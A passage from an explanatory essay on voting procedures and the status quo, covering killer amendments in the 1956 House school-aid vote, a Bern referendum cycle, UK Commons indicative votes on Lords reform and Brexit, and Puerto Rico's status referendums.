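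In the tactical version, members who wanted both aid and desegregation could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment. Riker argued that they did not because their constituents would not have understood such a vote. Mackie replies that when the same issues came up in 1957, the same members did vote against the amendment. *Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, in the Clarence Mitchell Papers, records that the House defeated the anti-segregation amendment that year and still killed the school bill. This is some evidence that the earlier bill lacked a majority even without the amendment, though the 1957 bill was a different one in a newly elected House.

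The main factual dispute is about the second group. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Mackie in 2003 all doubted that most southern Democrats had supported the original bill. If too few did, the status quo beat both versions of the bill, and there was neither a cycle nor a killer amendment. A report in Time soon after the vote named two causes, either of which could have been decisive: the split among Democrats over race and conservative Republicans' opposition to federal aid as such.

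Later evidence supports Riker. Finocchiaro and Jenkins describe the party leaders' whip count for the bill, which C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues found. Enough southern Democrats had answered "yes" or "leaning yes" to a vote on the bill alone for it to pass easily. Whip counts are private polls that party leaders take before important votes (Evans 2011, *Growing the Vote*). They are better evidence than guesses from later votes, because members gave their answers before the amendment had changed the choice. But members were telling their own leaders their intentions, and they might have acted differently under pressure from home.

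The order of voting mattered whichever account is right. Congress votes on the status quo last, so the status quo wins in a cycle of this kind. If the House had first voted on the original bill and the amended bill separately against the status quo, the results would have settled the historical dispute. If Riker is right about the original bill's support, this procedure would also have protected it, because only the original bill would have beaten the status quo and the unpopular amended version could not have eliminated it.

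Finocchiaro and Jenkins also searched for similar cases. From 1953 to 2004 the House defeated 134 measures on final passage, 26 of which it had amended by recorded vote. Six of the 26 failed the first test. By comparing how members divided on the amendment and on the final vote, they rated 12 of the rest unlikely, seven possible and only Powell's likely. After reading about the seven, they concluded that five cases in all, including Powell's, fitted the pattern. This count can miss cases because leaders may keep a bill off the floor when they expect a killer amendment, which leaves no votes to study.

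### Swiss ballots with three questions

Swiss voters can supply the comparison missing in the Powell case. Sometimes a citizens' initiative and an official counter-proposal appear on the same ballot. Until 1987, voters in national referendums could support only one of the two, and a proposal needed an absolute majority to pass. Suppose 35 per cent wanted the initiative, 25 per cent the counter-proposal and 40 per cent neither. Both would fail, even if everyone in the first two groups preferred either reform to the status quo.

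Under the newer procedure, voters answer three questions:

1. Do you prefer the first proposal to the status quo?
2. Do you prefer the second proposal to the status quo?
3. If both win, which of the two do you prefer?

The third answer counts only if both proposals win a majority. With two proposals, this procedure is the same as Shapiro and Talmon's 2019 rules, which it predates by decades.

The canton of Bern extended the procedure in 1993, so that citizens who oppose a new law can put their own version on the ballot next to parliament's. Bochsler (2010), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, studied the vote of 28 November 2004 on the pay of state employees. Under the status quo, everyone got an automatic rise each year. Parliament wanted to make all rises depend on performance. The opponents' version, the "people's amendment", split the money equally between automatic rises and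 rewards for performance. The total amount was the same in all three.

| Question | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's law or the status quo | 109,812 | 102,796 | 7,016 |
| People's amendment or the status quo | 104,144 | 106,832 | 2,688 |
| Parliament's law or the people's amendment | 101,586 | 106,863 | 5,277 |

Parliament's law beat the status quo, the status quo beat the people's amendment, and the people's amendment beat parliament's law. Parliament's law passed because it was the only proposal that beat the status quo, so the majority for the amendment over the law had no effect. Under the usual committee procedure, in which the status quo is voted on last, the old pay system would have survived.

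The newspaper Der Bund called the outcome a chance result, and some people blamed confused voters. Bochsler could not check individual ballots, because the canton publishes only totals for each municipality. But the three majorities were consistent in 354 of the 389 municipalities. These municipalities had 89 per cent of the voters, and their combined totals still form the same cycle. A municipality's majorities can be consistent even if some of its voters were not, but random mistakes would have tended to cancel out.

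Not many unusual voters are necessary to produce the cycle. The right-wing parties recommended parliament's law first, the status quo second and the people's amendment last, while the left-wing parties recommended exactly the reverse. A voter who followed one side therefore cancelled a voter who followed the other. Apart from these pairs, the published majorities fit a surplus of about 15,000 voters:

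- about 4,900 with the right-wing ranking
- about 4,000 who ranked the status quo first, then the people's amendment, then parliament's law
- about 6,100 who ranked the people's amendment first, then parliament's law, then the status quo

This is only one possible explanation of the totals, but each of the three rankings is sensible, and together they account for about 7 per cent of those who voted.

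The right-wing ranking is odd because the people's amendment lay halfway between the other two options, so someone who wanted pay to depend entirely on performance should have preferred it to a system with no performance pay. Bochsler considers whether some voters simply disliked mixed systems, but finds it more plausible that the right-wing parties were voting tactically. The parties said that they objected to automatic rises, but that objection applies even more strongly to the status quo. If 1,345 of those who voted against the people's amendment had voted for it, it would have beaten both rivals and become law.

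In that case the cycle existed on the ballots but not in people's real preferences. The episode also shows that, under any rule that first compares each proposal with the status quo, supporters of one reform can eliminate a more popular compromise by claiming to prefer the status quo to it. They risk keeping the status quo if their own proposal also fails. In Bern the tactic succeeded by a majority of 7,016 out of more than 212,000 votes.

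Bern's law also covers cycles among three or more successful proposals. The proposal that wins the most comparisons with the others passes, and if several tie, the one with the most votes in those comparisons passes. In Shapiro and Talmon's example with three voters and status quo d, each of the three proposals in the cycle wins one comparison and receives three votes in all, so they remain tied.

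### When every option loses

The British House of Commons has several times voted yes or no on each option in a list, with no vote comparing the options. On 4 February 2003 it did this for reform of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house. The government had removed most hereditary members in 1999 but let 92 stay until a further reform. MPs voted on how many members of a new chamber should be elected and on whether to abolish the upper house.

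| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the upper house | 172 | 390 |
| All members appointed | 245 | 323 |
| All members elected | 272 | 289 |
| 80 per cent elected | 281 | 284 |
| 60 per cent elected | 253 | 316 |

Three other mixtures, with 20, 40 and 50 per cent elected, failed without a count. If every "no" had meant that an MP preferred the existing House of Lords, the status quo would have been a Condorcet winner. But 323 MPs voted against a fully appointed house, which differed from the existing one mainly in having no hereditary members. Most of them probably voted "no" because they hoped an elected house would pass later in the evening, not because they wanted to keep the hereditary members.

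The result can be explained without a cycle. Apart from abolition, the options lie on a line from no elected members to all elected. If each MP had preferred the percentage nearer their own ideal, the option closest to the median MP's ideal would have been unbeaten by any other on the line. The procedure could not identify that option because MPs did not have to compare the options with each other or with the existing house. The 80 per cent option would have passed if two MPs had changed sides.

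In March 2007 the Commons voted again, and two options passed. MPs supported a fully elected house by 337 to 224 and an 80 per cent elected one by 305 to 267, but did not vote on which of the two they preferred. The Lords voted for a fully appointed chamber. A government bill for an 80 per cent elected house failed in 2012. The arrangement for the 92 hereditary members began as a temporary compromise and lasted for more than two decades.

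The Brexit votes of 2019 had a harder deadline. The Commons had rejected the government's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, so on 27 March MPs marked "yes" or "no" next to eight alternatives on a paper ballot. All eight lost. On 1 April they voted on four:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
| Membership of the single market with a customs arrangement | 261 | 282 |
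| A public vote on any agreement | 280 | 292 |
| Power for Parliament to prevent an exit without an agreement | 191 | 292 |

These options were not all mutually exclusive, because a public vote could follow any of the proposed agreements. An MP who supported a customs union might vote against it to improve the chances of a public vote. Cabinet ministers also abstained. The totals therefore cannot show whether any option would have beaten each of the others in a direct vote.

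The status quo was also ambiguous. The United Kingdom was still a member of the EU, but its membership was due to end automatically. If MPs agreed on nothing and the EU did not grant more time, the country would leave on 12 April without an agreement. MPs had rejected this default by 400 to 160 on 27 March. As with the school budgets that Romer and Rosenthal studied, the relevant comparison is with what happens if nothing passes. But the ballot paper listed leaving without an agreement as one of the options to approve or reject, not as the alternative to each of the others.

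Because of the deadlock, the EU extended the deadline to 31 October, and the United Kingdom had to take part in European elections that its government had hoped to avoid. In the meantime, voters and businesses did not know which rules would apply to them. The United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020, after a general election had produced a majority for a revised agreement. A procedure that keeps the status quo whenever proposals fail would not have helped, since nobody had the power to make that status quo last indefinitely.

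### A ballot without the status quo

Puerto Rico is a US territory with its own government. Its people have voted repeatedly on whether to change that status, though the US Congress makes the final decision. The organisers of these votes have treated the existing status differently almost every time.

| Year | How voters could support the existing status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | By choosing a definition its supporters rejected, or "none of the above" | None of the above 50.3%, statehood 46.5% |
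| 2012 | In a separate first question | 54% against keeping it; statehood 61% in the second question |
| 2017 | As one of the listed options | Statehood 97%, with a turnout of 23% after a boycott |
| 2020 | By voting "no" to statehood | Statehood 52.5% |
| 2024 | No such option | Statehood about 59%, free association about 30%, independence about 12% |

Puerto Rico's November 2024 referendum offered statehood, independence, and independence in free association with the United States, a sovereign country with a treaty-based partnership. Statehood won more than half of the valid votes, so it beat each of the other two options among those voters. But the existing status was not on the ballot, so voters could not compare statehood with it. Anyone who wanted no change had to leave the ballot blank, spoil it or ignore the question.

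Defenders of the 2024 ballot, which omitted the existing status, argued that voters had already ruled it out in 2012, when 54 per cent rejected it. They also pointed to a bill offering the same three choices, which the US House of Representatives had passed in December 2022. But a vote against the status quo in general is not a vote for any particular replacement. Suppose that 46 per cent want to keep the status quo, 34 per cent want statehood and 20 per cent want independence. Then 54 per cent reject the status quo, but if those who want independence like statehood least, the status quo beats statehood by 66 to 34.

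On the second question in 2012, statehood won 61 per cent of the votes for one of the alternatives but 45 per cent of all ballots, because about half a million people left the question blank. Some of the blanks came from supporters of the existing status, which was not an option on that question, and some may have come from people with no opinion. Nobody can tell how many came from each group, because a blank does not record a preference.

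The 2020 yes/no vote on statehood is the clearest test of viability. A "no" left the existing status in force, whatever the voter's reason, and statehood won by 5 percentage points. The vote did not establish whether free association would also have beaten the status quo, or by how much. If the 2024 ballot had asked a similar yes/no question about each of the three choices, plus a question comparing the successful ones, voters could have shown on the same day which choices beat the status quo and which of those they preferred. The existing status would still have remained in force until Congress acted, just as it remained in force after every one of these votes.
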